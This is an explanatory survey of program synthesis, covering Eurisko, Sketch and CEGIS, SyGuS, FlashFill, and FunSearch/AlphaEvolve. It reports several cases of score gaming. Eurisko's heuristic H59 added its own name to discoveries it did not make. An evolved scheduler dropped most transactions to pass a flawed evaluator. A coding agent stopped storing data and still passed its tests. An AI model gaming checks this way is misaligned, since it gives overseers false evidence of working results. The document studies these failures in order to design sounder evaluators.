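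In one case Lenat traced, one heuristic was to generalise any operator that had often succeeded. The heuristic H12 had often succeeded, so the task of generalising it went onto the agenda. When that task ran, another heuristic detected that H12's quick relevance test joined its conditions with AND, and created a copy that used OR instead. The copy passed the quick test much more often but was relevant no more often, so it only wasted time.

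Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake:

- Never replace AND with OR in an IF slot of a heuristic.
- Never generalise a heuristic's quick relevance test.
- Never change the main connective in a slot.

Most lessons drawn from a single failure are too general, so Eurisko followed each rule only with some probability and recorded how well it performed. It permanently kept the first rule and a variant of the second. Eurisko kept the same kind of records for the rest of the system. Tasks in the 1981 log have a field naming the heuristics that should get credit for them.

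Many edits were much less interesting than this one. A heuristic called H1 looks for narrower versions of things that are only sometimes useful. In the log, it was applied to itself and produced five variants. One differed from H1 only by missing some words from the English summary, and another had a 9 instead of a 13 in an instruction for printing a message. At the 118th task, Lenat interrupted the run and went through the code by hand.

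Eurisko also rewrote parts of its own Lisp code. It correctly conjectured that EQ, a fast test of whether two things are the same object in memory, is a stricter form of EQUAL, which compares their contents. It then tried substituting each for the other in its own functions. Lenat found that most changes from EQUAL to EQ were bugs and most changes from EQ to EQUAL were useless, with an occasional improvement. In about 500 hours of running on mathematics, Eurisko produced 200 concepts that it, and later Lenat, rated as interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

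### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko did better at a war game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules, and the fleets' designs decide most battles. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game, including its weapons, armour and types of damage. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, similar to the fleets most human entrants brought and to the one the game's designers had found best using their own computer model. Eurisko varied the fleet, simulated battles that took between 2 and 30 minutes each, and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. It used those rules to guide its next changes. This took 1,300 hours of computer time.

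The fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and sank about 5 of the enemy's 20. By the fifth exchange the enemy had none left. The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. Eurisko found this design when a lifeboat was the only survivor of an otherwise bad fleet. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if Eurisko were losing, this ship could hold the front line while all the others withdrew for repairs, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

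Eurisko won again in 1982 under new rules, this time mainly with fast, unarmoured ships. Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, in a LessWrong entry on Eurisko, write that the organisers had changed the rules only a week beforehand. Afterwards, they write, the organisers told Lenat they would cancel the competition if he entered again, and he agreed to stay away.

Several of the winning ideas exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first such hit left 100, which was still enough. The rule book was an inaccurate specification of naval warfare, and Eurisko's search found the gaps just as a search for short sorting programs finds the one that returns an empty list. This was acceptable to Lenat because his aim was to win the tournament.

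Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. Each morning he went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He also caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of Eurisko's time. He wrote that Eurisko had come up with all the innovative designs, and that neither of them could have won alone. There is some reason to doubt that last claim, because he also reported that a similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981, apparently without help from any such program. He did not report running the same battle simulator with only random changes, which would have shown how much the heuristics contributed in this game. In a separate simulation of biological evolution, he found that random mutation made almost no progress, while mutation guided by heuristics made rapid progress.

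Outsiders could not examine Eurisko for about 40 years because Lenat did not release the source code. White_Flame (2023), in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, recounts finding it in SAILDART, an archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory. Lenat's files there were password-protected until his death in 2023. Another enthusiast has since run Eurisko "with almost no changes" in a revived version of Interlisp, the Lisp dialect Lenat used. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the code with Lenat's papers. The tournament runs were on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not include the version that won.

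### The heuristic that credited itself

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999, almost the highest possible. Lenat could not see at first what was so good about it. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is an early example of code written by a program exploiting the score that was supposed to measure the code's usefulness.

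Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code and could have altered any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. The same precaution matters in newer systems that use language models to evolve heuristics to improve a score. Another of Eurisko's heuristics was that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, it was among the first that Eurisko deleted. Lenat also let Eurisko rewrite its control loop, but he reported that every attempt caused bugs.

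Verifying that Eurisko assigned credit properly would have required a specification of proper credit. A natural first attempt is that for every heuristic h and conjecture c,

credited(h, c) ⇒ contributed(h, c).

"Contributed" is hard to define. If it means that h ran while Eurisko was working on c, H59 may count as contributing, because it ran in order to add its name. A better definition is that Eurisko would not have reached c without h, but this is much harder to establish from a record of the run.

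Given a definition, the next step is to prove that no rule can break the condition. If I(s) means that all credit in state s is proper, then every rule r must satisfy

I(s) ⇒ I(r(s))

for every state s. In an ordinary program the set of rules is fixed, so this is a finite list of proof obligations. Eurisko kept writing new rules, and each would have needed its own proof before it first ran. The condition would also have to say that the proof checker itself is unchanged, or a rule could get around it by editing the checker. Because of Rice's theorem, such a checker would have had to reject some good heuristics too, though probably fewer once Lenat had divided the code into short slots.

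Lenat's protected code suggests an easier solution. If only protected code can write to the credit records, and that code independently determines which heuristics deserve credit, then one proof about the code and its protection covers every rule that Eurisko might later write. Lenat gave no such proof, and even a perfect one would show only that the records were accurate. A heuristic could still earn a high worth without tampering with the records, by producing conjectures that Eurisko overrated. Nobody had a formal specification of a useful heuristic, so the only checks on usefulness were each heuristic's track record and Lenat's morning reviews, and reading the code had not been enough for H59.

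## Sketch: completing an algorithm outline with a solver

Programmers working on small routines can often supply a specification, which Lenat did not have for checking Eurisko's heuristics. They can write a slow, obvious version of the routine that is easy to trust, and they remember roughly how the fast version works, but not its details. In Sketch, a programming language and synthesizer that Armando Solar-Lezama and others developed at the University of California, Berkeley, the programmer writes the structure of the fast version and leaves holes for the details. A solver then fills the holes so that the fast version gives the same results as the slow one.

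The group's earlier tool, StreamBit, transformed a specification with rules that preserve its meaning, much as KIDS did. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, by Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, reports that a programmer used StreamBit to produce an implementation of the DES cipher in one afternoon, and that it ran nearly as fast as the fastest public version. But only one of StreamBit's developers could write non-trivial outlines for it, because they had to be written as rewriting rules. In Sketch, an outline is ordinary code with gaps. It serves the same purpose as one of Kestrel's algorithm theories, but for a single routine.

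### Writing a sketch

Programmers write a hole as ??, which stands for an unknown whole number. *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a two-line example. The first line sets y to x × ??, and the second asserts that y equals x + x. The solver fills in 2. A hole can also stand for a choice between pieces of code. To swap two numbers without a third variable, a programmer may remember only that the trick combines them three times with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit. The sketch leaves open which of the two variables each step overwrites, and the solver finds the right order (y, x, y) in less than a second.

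The specification is either a set of assertions or a reference implementation, which is a slow version of the program. A reference implementation is a formal specification because it defines the output for every input, but a programmer can write one without using formal logic. The solver will reproduce any bug in the reference implementation.

Let Q(h, x) mean that the program behaves correctly on input x when h fills the holes. The solver has to establish that

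∃h ∀x Q(h, x),

or in words, that there is a filling h such that for all inputs x the specification holds. Trying every combination is hopeless. Solar-Lezama reports that even simple sketches can have 2³² possible inputs, and some have more than 2³⁰⁰ possible fillings.

### Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis

Sketch relies on a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true or reports that none exist. SAT solvers are good at questions of the form "is there a value such that …", but the formula above also contains "for all". Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) gets around this by alternating between two simpler questions:

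- Is there a filling h that works on the few inputs collected so far?
- Is there an input x on which the program with this h fails?

If the solver finds such an x, the loop adds this counterexample to the collection and repeats. If there is no such x, the program is correct on all inputs. If no filling works even on the collected inputs, the sketch has no solution.

A small example can be worked by hand. The task is to isolate the lowest set bit of a 4-bit number, meaning to keep its rightmost 1 and turn every other bit to 0. For 12, which is 1100 in binary, the answer is 0100, or 4. The programmer remembers that the trick combines x with something minus x, and writes

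f(x) = x AND (h − x),

where AND keeps only the bits that are 1 in both numbers, and h is the hole. Arithmetic is modulo 16, so 5 − 8 is 13.

Suppose the first input is 8, or 1000. The correct answer is 8, so h − 8 must have its top bit set, which is true for h from 0 to 7. The solver picks 5. On input 1 this gives 1 AND 4, which is 0 instead of 1, so 1 is a counterexample. To get input 1 right, h − 1 must be odd, so h must be even. The loop continues like this:

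| Inputs so far | Values of h that remain | Solver tries | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 to 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 8, 1 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 8, 1, 2 | 0, 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8, 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | none of the 16 inputs |

The result is x AND (0 − x). Four inputs were enough because each halved the number of candidates. Input 1 ruled out candidates 3 and 7 along with 5, although the solver never tried 3 or 7. *Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3*, a tutorial, adds that a counterexample usually represents many other inputs that the program mishandles. If a candidate fails on 2 because it mishandles positive even numbers, the next candidate will often handle all of them.

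Solar-Lezama's claim that a few inputs will be enough is an empirical hypothesis, not a guarantee. In tests on 30 problems, the loop needed roughly one extra round for every 15 doublings of the number of candidates. The worst case was a sketch that adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table that the solver had to fill in. Each input reveals only one entry, so the loop needed about as many rounds as there are possible inputs.

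### Ciphers, bit tricks and multiplication

Sketch solved the same lowest-bit problem for 32-bit numbers in less than a second, from a slightly different outline. A harder task is to count the 1s in a 16-bit number without looking at each bit in turn. The outline repeats one line,

x = (x AND ??) + ((x >> ??) AND ??),

where >> shifts the bits to the right, and the number of repetitions is also a hole. Solar-Lezama and Tancau's group reported that the solver took 21 rounds and 17 minutes on a 1.3 GHz Pentium 3. It shifted by 1, 2, 8 and 4 places, where the textbook version shifts by 1, 2, 4 and 8, but the result is just as fast.

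Their largest case was AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. Fast implementations replace most of the work in each round of the cipher with lookups in four tables. A programmer would normally have to work out the algebra behind the tables and write a separate program to fill them. The group instead copied the slow definition from the official standard, wrote a sketch of fewer than 20 lines, and left the tables empty. The solver found all 32,768 bits of the tables in 79 minutes, after 655 iterations. The resulting code ran 50,000 encryptions in 21.3 milliseconds, compared with 19.7 milliseconds for the hand-optimised version in OpenSSL and almost 20 seconds for the slow definition.

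For large integers, the group used Sketch to complete Karatsuba's multiplication method. Split each number into two halves, so that x = x₁b + x₀ and y = y₁b + y₀. The schoolbook method multiplies halves four times, while Karatsuba's needs only three multiplications. The outline keeps x₁y₁ and x₀y₀ and guesses that one more product of two unknown sums will be enough. The completed formula is

xy = (b² + b)x₁y₁ − b(x₁ − x₀)(y₁ − y₀) + (b + 1)x₀y₀.

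Both papers on Sketch print a plus sign before the second term, which would make 12 × 34 equal 428 instead of 408. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, since the solver had checked the code.

In all these cases, a person supplied the idea that makes the program fast, as with Kestrel's schedulers. The solver filled in the details that are tedious and easy to get wrong.

### Growing searches and bounded checks

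Every extra bit in a hole doubles the number of possible fillings. For counting 1s, the solver needed 0.1 seconds for 4-bit numbers (77 bits of holes), 1.2 seconds for 8-bit numbers (109 bits) and 1,019 seconds for 16-bit numbers (173 bits). The difficulty also depends on how much the holes affect each other. AES had far more bits to fill, but the solver can work out each table entry largely independently of the others. In the counting problem, a wrong shift in one step affects everything after it.

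Searches over whole expressions grow in a similar way. *Program Synthesis Explained* (2015) counts the programs that can be built from two variables, addition and subtraction. There are 200 with operations nested two deep and 88,200 with three.

Programmers can shorten the search by supplying more of the algorithm. In another set of runs on the 16-bit counting problem, the solver took 1,594 seconds without hints. When the programmer specified that the first shift is 1 and each later shift is a multiple of the one before, the time fell to 22 seconds. It fell to 2.6 seconds when the programmer specified all the shifts and the number of repetitions, and stated that both masks in each step are the same. Such hints are useful if the programmer knows those details, but each one leaves less of the algorithm for the solver to work out.

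Writing the outline can be difficult too. Solar-Lezama found that programmers often forgot to include an option that the solution needed, such as an empty pointer in code for linked lists. The solver then reports that the outline can't be completed, and finding the reason can be harder than debugging a complete program. He also called the lack of studies of whether Sketch makes programmers more productive "one of the great omissions" of the work. The examples show that a solver can replace some hand-coding, but not how much time it saves overall.

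Sketch can fully verify some programs but not others. A routine for 32-bit numbers has finitely many inputs, and the SAT solver can cover them all without running the program on each, so Sketch proves that the completed routine matches the reference. Programs that work on integers or lists of any size have infinitely many inputs, so Sketch checks them only up to a bound. It checked most of its integer examples on inputs from 0 to 8, list reversal on lists of fewer than four elements, and Karatsuba's method on numbers of up to 12 bits.

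A program can pass a bounded check and still be wrong. Suppose the lowest-bit routine has to work on 8-bit numbers, but the solver checks only inputs from 0 to 15. Filling the hole with 16 passes every check, because 16 − x and 0 − x have the same last four bits. But on input 16, the program returns 16 AND 0, which is 0 instead of 16. Solar-Lezama found that the integer programs were also correct beyond the bound, but only by examining the short pieces of code by hand.

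### Syntax-guided synthesis and FlashFill

Researchers turned the idea behind Sketch into a standard problem called syntax-guided synthesis, or SyGuS. Each SyGuS problem consists of a grammar of permitted expressions and a logical formula that defines correct behaviour. The solver must find an expression from the grammar that makes the formula true for all inputs. The common format made an annual competition possible, starting in 2014.

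*Search-based Program Synthesis* measures progress with the task of finding the largest of n numbers. In the first competition, every solver could handle two numbers, one could handle three, and none could handle four. By 2017 solvers could handle 21, although that took 35 minutes and produced an expression of size 1,621. Researchers also used a SyGuS solver to redesign a cryptographic circuit so that its timing would not reveal secret data, and the result was smaller than a hand-designed version.

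FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013, is the relative of Sketch that reached the most ordinary users. Solar-Lezama calls it the first commercial application of program synthesis. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method behind it. The synthesizer searches a small language for manipulating text and usually takes a fraction of a second to find a program that fits the user's examples. Many programs normally fit, so FlashFill ranks them by machine learning and runs the most likely one on the remaining rows, according to Microsoft's *Flash Fill Gives Excel a Smart Charge*.

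One such program turns "Nancy FreeHafer" into "FreeHafer, N." by taking everything after the first space and adding a comma, the first letter and a full stop. It would turn "Mary Ann Smith" into "Ann Smith, M.". No solver can find this error, because the examples don't determine what should happen to people with two first names. The user has to notice the bad row and correct it, which gives the synthesizer another example. This works well for a short column that someone will read anyway, but a user could easily miss a mistake in row 40,000.

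### Language models against symbolic solvers

Language models can also take formal specifications as input, so they might replace these solvers. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared the two approaches on four kinds of task. One was reactive synthesis, a modern form of Church's problem, which means building a finite-state machine that satisfies a formula about its behaviour over time. The others were solving SyGuS problems, completing sketches of protocols for networks of computers, and completing sketches of recursive functions.

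For each task, a leading symbolic tool ran on ordinary processors. OpenAI's GPT-5 had one attempt per problem, while Qwen2.5-Coder, a smaller open model, could retry until it succeeded or ran out of time. The limit was 15 minutes for recursive functions and 10 minutes for everything else. Separate checkers tested the models' answers. The table gives the number of problems solved. For reactive synthesis, it uses each model's better output format.

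| Task | Problems | Symbolic tool | GPT-5 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive synthesis | 433 | 396 (ltlsynt) | 229 | 50 |
| SyGuS | 148 | 137 (cvc5) | 143 | 96 |
| Protocol sketches | 171 | 140 (PolySemist) | 136 | 102 |
| Recursive functions | 42 | 41 (Cataclyst) | 41 | 39 |

GPT-5 did about as well as the symbolic tools except in reactive synthesis, where it trailed partly because of the rules of the comparison. It reached its output limit on 72 problems, and the checker timed out on another 41. The checker also timed out on 42 of ltlsynt's answers, but Egolf and colleagues counted those as solved because ltlsynt's method guarantees a correct result. Even when only answers that passed the checker are counted, ltlsynt led by 354 to 229. Both language models are now well behind the best available, so newer ones would probably do better.

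The symbolic tools were also faster than GPT-5. On the problems each solved, cvc5 averaged 1.8 seconds and GPT-5 averaged 29. In reactive synthesis, the averages were 4.6 and 107 seconds. But the two approaches often failed on different problems. Together they solved 147 of the 148 SyGuS problems, which is a good reason to run both when a checker is available.

The standard of correctness also varied between tasks. The protocol checker covered only networks of a fixed size, and the checker for recursive functions searched for counterexamples but did not prove that there were none. Passing either check therefore doesn't prove that a program is correct for all inputs, whether a solver or a language model generated it.

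The grammar narrows a symbolic tool's search, but for a language model it is one more condition to satisfy. When Egolf and colleagues dropped the grammar from the protocol tasks, GPT-5 solved 149 of them, more than PolySemist had solved with the grammar.

Qwen also wasted many of its attempts on repeated answers. Only 7,326 of its 16,824 answers to the protocol problems were distinct, and it gave just two distinct answers in 516 attempts at one recursive function. CEGIS never repeats a failed candidate, because it keeps the counterexample that ruled that candidate out. Egolf and colleagues did not show the models any counterexamples or earlier failures, because they wanted to measure what the models could do on their own.

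## FunSearch and AlphaEvolve: heuristics evolved against a score

FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, puts some of the best programs so far into each new prompt and asks a language model for a better one. Egolf and colleagues did not show the models any earlier attempts when they compared language models with symbolic solvers. FunSearch also replaces the formal specification with a score. This suits problems where nobody knows what the best answer looks like, but a short program can measure how good any answer is.

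### How FunSearch works

The method in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) requires a person to supply an evaluator and a starting program. The starting program works best as a skeleton that is complete except for one function. For packing items into bins, the skeleton goes through the items in order, calls the function to give each bin a priority, and puts the item into the bin with the highest priority. The language model writes only the priority function. This function is like a hole in Sketch, except that it can contain any code and no solver proves that the result is right.

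Each round has four steps:

1. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function and lists them in order of score. Below them it adds the header of a third version, with no body.
2. The language model writes the missing body.
3. The evaluator runs the completed program on a set of inputs. It discards programs that crash, run too long or produce invalid output, and scores the rest.
4. The scored program joins the database, from which FunSearch draws the next pair.

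FunSearch groups together programs that have the same score on every input. It then picks group i, with overall score sᵢ, with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T).

If T is 1, a group that scores 12 is about seven times as likely to be picked as one that scores 10, so weaker programs are still sometimes picked. Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter programs. It also divides the database into "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a top program from a surviving island, so stuck searches don't use up all the computation. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a fast model called Codey and sampled about a million programs for their results.

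### A heuristic for packing bins

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The first-fit heuristic puts each item into the first bin with enough room. Best fit, which FunSearch started from, puts it into the bin with the least room that can still hold it.

Several of the heuristics it found share one idea, which is to use the tightest bin only if the item almost fills it. A simplified version, with a cut-off of 2 chosen for illustration, fits into a few lines of Python:

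```python
def priority(item, room):        # room: space in each bin that can hold the item
    gap = room - item            # space left after packing
    score = -gap                 # best fit: prefer the smallest gap
    tightest = gap.argmin()
    if gap[tightest] > 2:        # not a tight fit,
        score[tightest] = -1000  # so save this bin for a later item
    return score
```

Suppose no item is smaller than 20, an item of size 30 arrives, and two bins have 38 and 55 units of room. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 8, which is too small for any later item. This program puts it in the second bin and leaves 25, which a small item can still use. The first bin stays open for an item of 36 to 38.

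Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins each heuristic used than a lower bound on the number needed. OR1 and OR4 are standard benchmarks, and OR4 has more items. The item sizes in the other two sets follow a Weibull distribution, which resembles the distributions in many real scheduling problems.

| Heuristic | OR1 | OR4 | Weibull, 5,000 items | Weibull, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
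| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

If the lower bound is 2,000 bins, an excess of 3.98% means about 80 extra bins, and 0.68% means about 14.

### Evolving the idea along with the code

Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Heuristics*, reached similar results with only 2,000 model queries. Their system, EoH, stores each heuristic as a few sentences of prose, which they call a thought, and the code that implements it. The model writes the thought before the code.

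EoH uses five kinds of prompt. Two show the model several heuristics and ask for a new one, either as different from them as possible or built on an idea they share. The other three show it a single heuristic and ask it to improve the heuristic, change its parameters or remove redundant parts. In the bin-packing runs, each prompt produced 20 new heuristics per generation, and EoH kept the best 20 overall.

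EoH did much better when it evolved prose thoughts and code together than when it evolved either alone. On Weibull problems with 5,000 items, it averaged 0.66% excess bins over three runs with both, 2.57% with code alone, and 2.13% with thoughts alone, which it turned into code only for scoring. Lenat's AM had stalled because small edits to half a page of Lisp rarely produced anything useful. EoH's combination may work because a thought is short enough to change in one step, and the model can then rewrite all the code to fit it.

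The thought describing a heuristic can also help a human reader, but it is not a specification. The evaluator scores only the code, so a heuristic can score well even if its description is wrong.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, in 2025. It can change entire codebases instead of one function. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and matrix-multiplication kernels (small routines that do heavy arithmetic on a specialised chip) among AlphaEvolve's uses.

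Scheduling jobs in a data centre is a bin-packing problem in which each machine has limited processors and memory. If a machine runs out of memory, its idle processors are wasted. AlphaEvolve evolved a short function that scores each machine based on what the job needs and what the machine has free. Novikov and colleagues, who introduced AlphaEvolve, reported that the function recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. They preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), partly because it performed better. Engineers could also interpret and debug the code, predict what it would do, and deploy it easily. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had made a similar case for FunSearch, adding that it is hard to verify that a neural network meets a design specification.

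AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks in a kernel used to train Gemini, Google's language model. Novikov and colleagues reported that the rule made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Gemini models also propose AlphaEvolve's changes, so the rule is close to code that Gemini wrote for itself, although it became part of the training software and not of the trained model.

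In 2026, researchers applied such systems to a wider range of problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve to improve code that runs on Google's AI chips and computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. AlphaEvolve returns only correct programs with top scores to its database. Other groups have evolved heuristics for compilers and chip design.

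People still had a lot to do, but much of the manual work had moved from the program to the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led the system to valid solutions.

### Do simple methods work as well?

Good results from AlphaEvolve don't show that evolution was necessary. A person could also ask a model for many separate programs and keep the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, with two simple methods:

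- **Random sampling** asks for programs independently and keeps the best.
- **Sequential sampling** asks for a batch of programs, then shows the model a random selection of those that ran and asks for another batch. It does not favour high scores.

Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models and was given the same minimal hints. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. On ten optimisation problems from programming contests, random sampling and sequential sampling each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

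How people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. When the task was to lower an upper bound in an uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three tested methods improved it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem to cover a larger class of functions, the three methods all reached 0.3482. Hints also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result for packing circles in all three runs with expert advice in the prompt, but in only one of three without it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in which mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, also reports that telling it about a relevant theorem could decide whether it succeeded. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a very simple search that started from good existing algorithms had a better average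 rank than six more elaborate methods in five of six settings.

Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so their exact counts are unreliable. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show why in *Evolution or Illusion?*, where they ran three evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about moving data cheaply between clouds, one of the systems, EvoX, had the worst expected score from a single run but the best score when each system could keep the best of its 40 runs. Still, if evolution had a large advantage on the problems Gideoni and colleagues tested, random sampling would be unlikely to keep up so often.

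The comparison is also weaker evidence about AlphaEvolve than about ShinkaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve is not public. On the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve had found 593, while ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and each of the two simple methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to its search method.

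Other experiments favour evolution. Liu and colleagues found that 10,000 independent samples from GPT-3.5 averaged 2.44% excess bins, far worse than EoH's 0.66% from 2,000 queries. GPT-3.5 is much weaker than Gemini 2.5, and a stronger model may find in one attempt what a weaker one needs many rounds to reach. The tasks also differed. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran each method five times on the same budget and reported better and more consistent results than its baselines. Its system requests several different programs in one call, and more when the search stalls.

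Travis Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, began with a more elaborate design. His agent had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, test its code and explain any difference from the prediction. It wrote an algorithm for finding DNA patterns that outperformed STREME, a standard tool, and ran 11 times faster. Smith then tested ten versions of the procedure against repeated sampling from the same model, and seven failed to beat it. The full procedure did worse than sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens. He concluded that AlphaEvolve's designers were right to rely on many candidates and outside selection. But repeated sampling also relies on both, so his result supports Gideoni's simple methods at least as well.

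In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four systems to see what happens during a search. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks and used a standard optimiser to tune only the numbers in them, with 24 evaluator calls per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. On these tasks, the model was mainly useful for finding the structure, and a tool that uses less compute could have filled in the constants, much as the solver does in Sketch.

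### Exact checks and sampled scores

How a program was found doesn't matter if the evaluator can check the required property exactly. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications, and applying Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which Smith describes as the first improvement in 56 years. Each of the 48 products multiplies a weighted sum of entries of A by a weighted sum of entries of B. The answer's entries are weighted sums of these products. The method is correct if

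Σᵣ uᵣ(i) vᵣ(j) wᵣ(k) = T(i, j, k)

for all i, j and k from 1 to 16. Here u, v and w are the weights, r runs over the 48 products, and T is 1 if entry i of A times entry j of B belongs in entry k of the answer, and 0 otherwise. A computer can check these 4,096 equations almost instantly, and together they prove the method correct for all matrices.

Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, used a similarly exact check. They looked for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns crossing only at ones. Checking an 11-by-21 grid means testing 219,450 combinations of rows and columns. The search cost less than $30 per grid size. It settled three open cases by finding grids that reached upper bounds other mathematicians had proved, and it gave lower bounds for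 41 more. The check guarantees that a grid is valid but not that it is the best possible. The search found the known optimum in only four of seven settled cases, so some of the 41 bounds can probably be improved.

A skeleton can also guarantee that every result is valid. Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with no three in a line. Their skeleton adds a point only if it doesn't break this rule, so even a nonsensical priority function produces a valid cap set, though perhaps a small one.

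The evaluator can only estimate performance on future inputs from a sample. Liu and colleagues tested the bin-packing heuristic published with FunSearch on bins of capacity 500 instead of 100. With 5,000 or more items it still beat best fit, but with 1,000 items it used 6.75% too many bins, compared with 4.50% for best fit. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) points out that FunSearch and later work considered only two distributions of item sizes. Pelleriti and colleagues found the same weakness in programs for coding contests. Rescoring the programs on private tests showed that two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points.

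Testing on new samples can't help if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. In one of Oved and colleagues' tasks, programs had to order the 100 database transactions in each of three workloads so that they would finish quickly. The evaluator checked that each schedule was a permutation of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained all of them. The highest-scoring program scheduled one transaction per workload and dropped the other 297. It scored 21,277, while the best program that did all the work scored 4,386. A sorting specification that accepts an empty list as output has the same flaw. Only two of that system's 40 runs found the exploit, so a longer search can make a faulty evaluator more dangerous.

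The same thing can happen in ordinary software development. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed all the tests. The people who asked for a faster database probably thought storing data was too obvious to mention, but the search can drop any requirement the evaluator leaves out in order to gain speed. Eurisko's H59 had exploited its score in a similar way.

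Lorica also describes a project that combines a score with a proof. Lean-zip is a compression program written in Lean, with a proof that

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every input x. AI agents repeatedly changed the code to make it faster, and a change could stay only if the proof still worked. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB in 4.57 seconds, while a version in the Rust language took 5.77, though other libraries were faster still. The proof alone would also accept a compressor that returns its input unchanged, so the project needs the benchmark as well.

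Evaluators may soon need to be harder to exploit. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, used the evaluator's scores to train the language model during the search. This improved the results of FunSearch, EoH and OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve. But if the evaluator has a gap, such training will also reward the model for exploiting it.

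### Whether evolved programs stay readable

Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable, meaning easier to understand than a list of numbers. That standard is easy to meet when the list contains more than 200,000 vectors. But they gave one good example of learning from the code. A program for a problem related to cap sets treated 12 coordinates as four groups of three. The researchers noticed this, confirmed that the result had a matching symmetry, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. FunSearch had already raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and the restricted search raised it to 2.2202.

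Evolved programs seem to grow only modestly, at least in short runs. Pelleriti and colleagues found that over 100 rounds, the best program for a mathematical task typically grew to 1.33 times its original length. Programs for contest problems, which were long to begin with, stayed about the same length. One reason may be that about 30% of the lines the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier.

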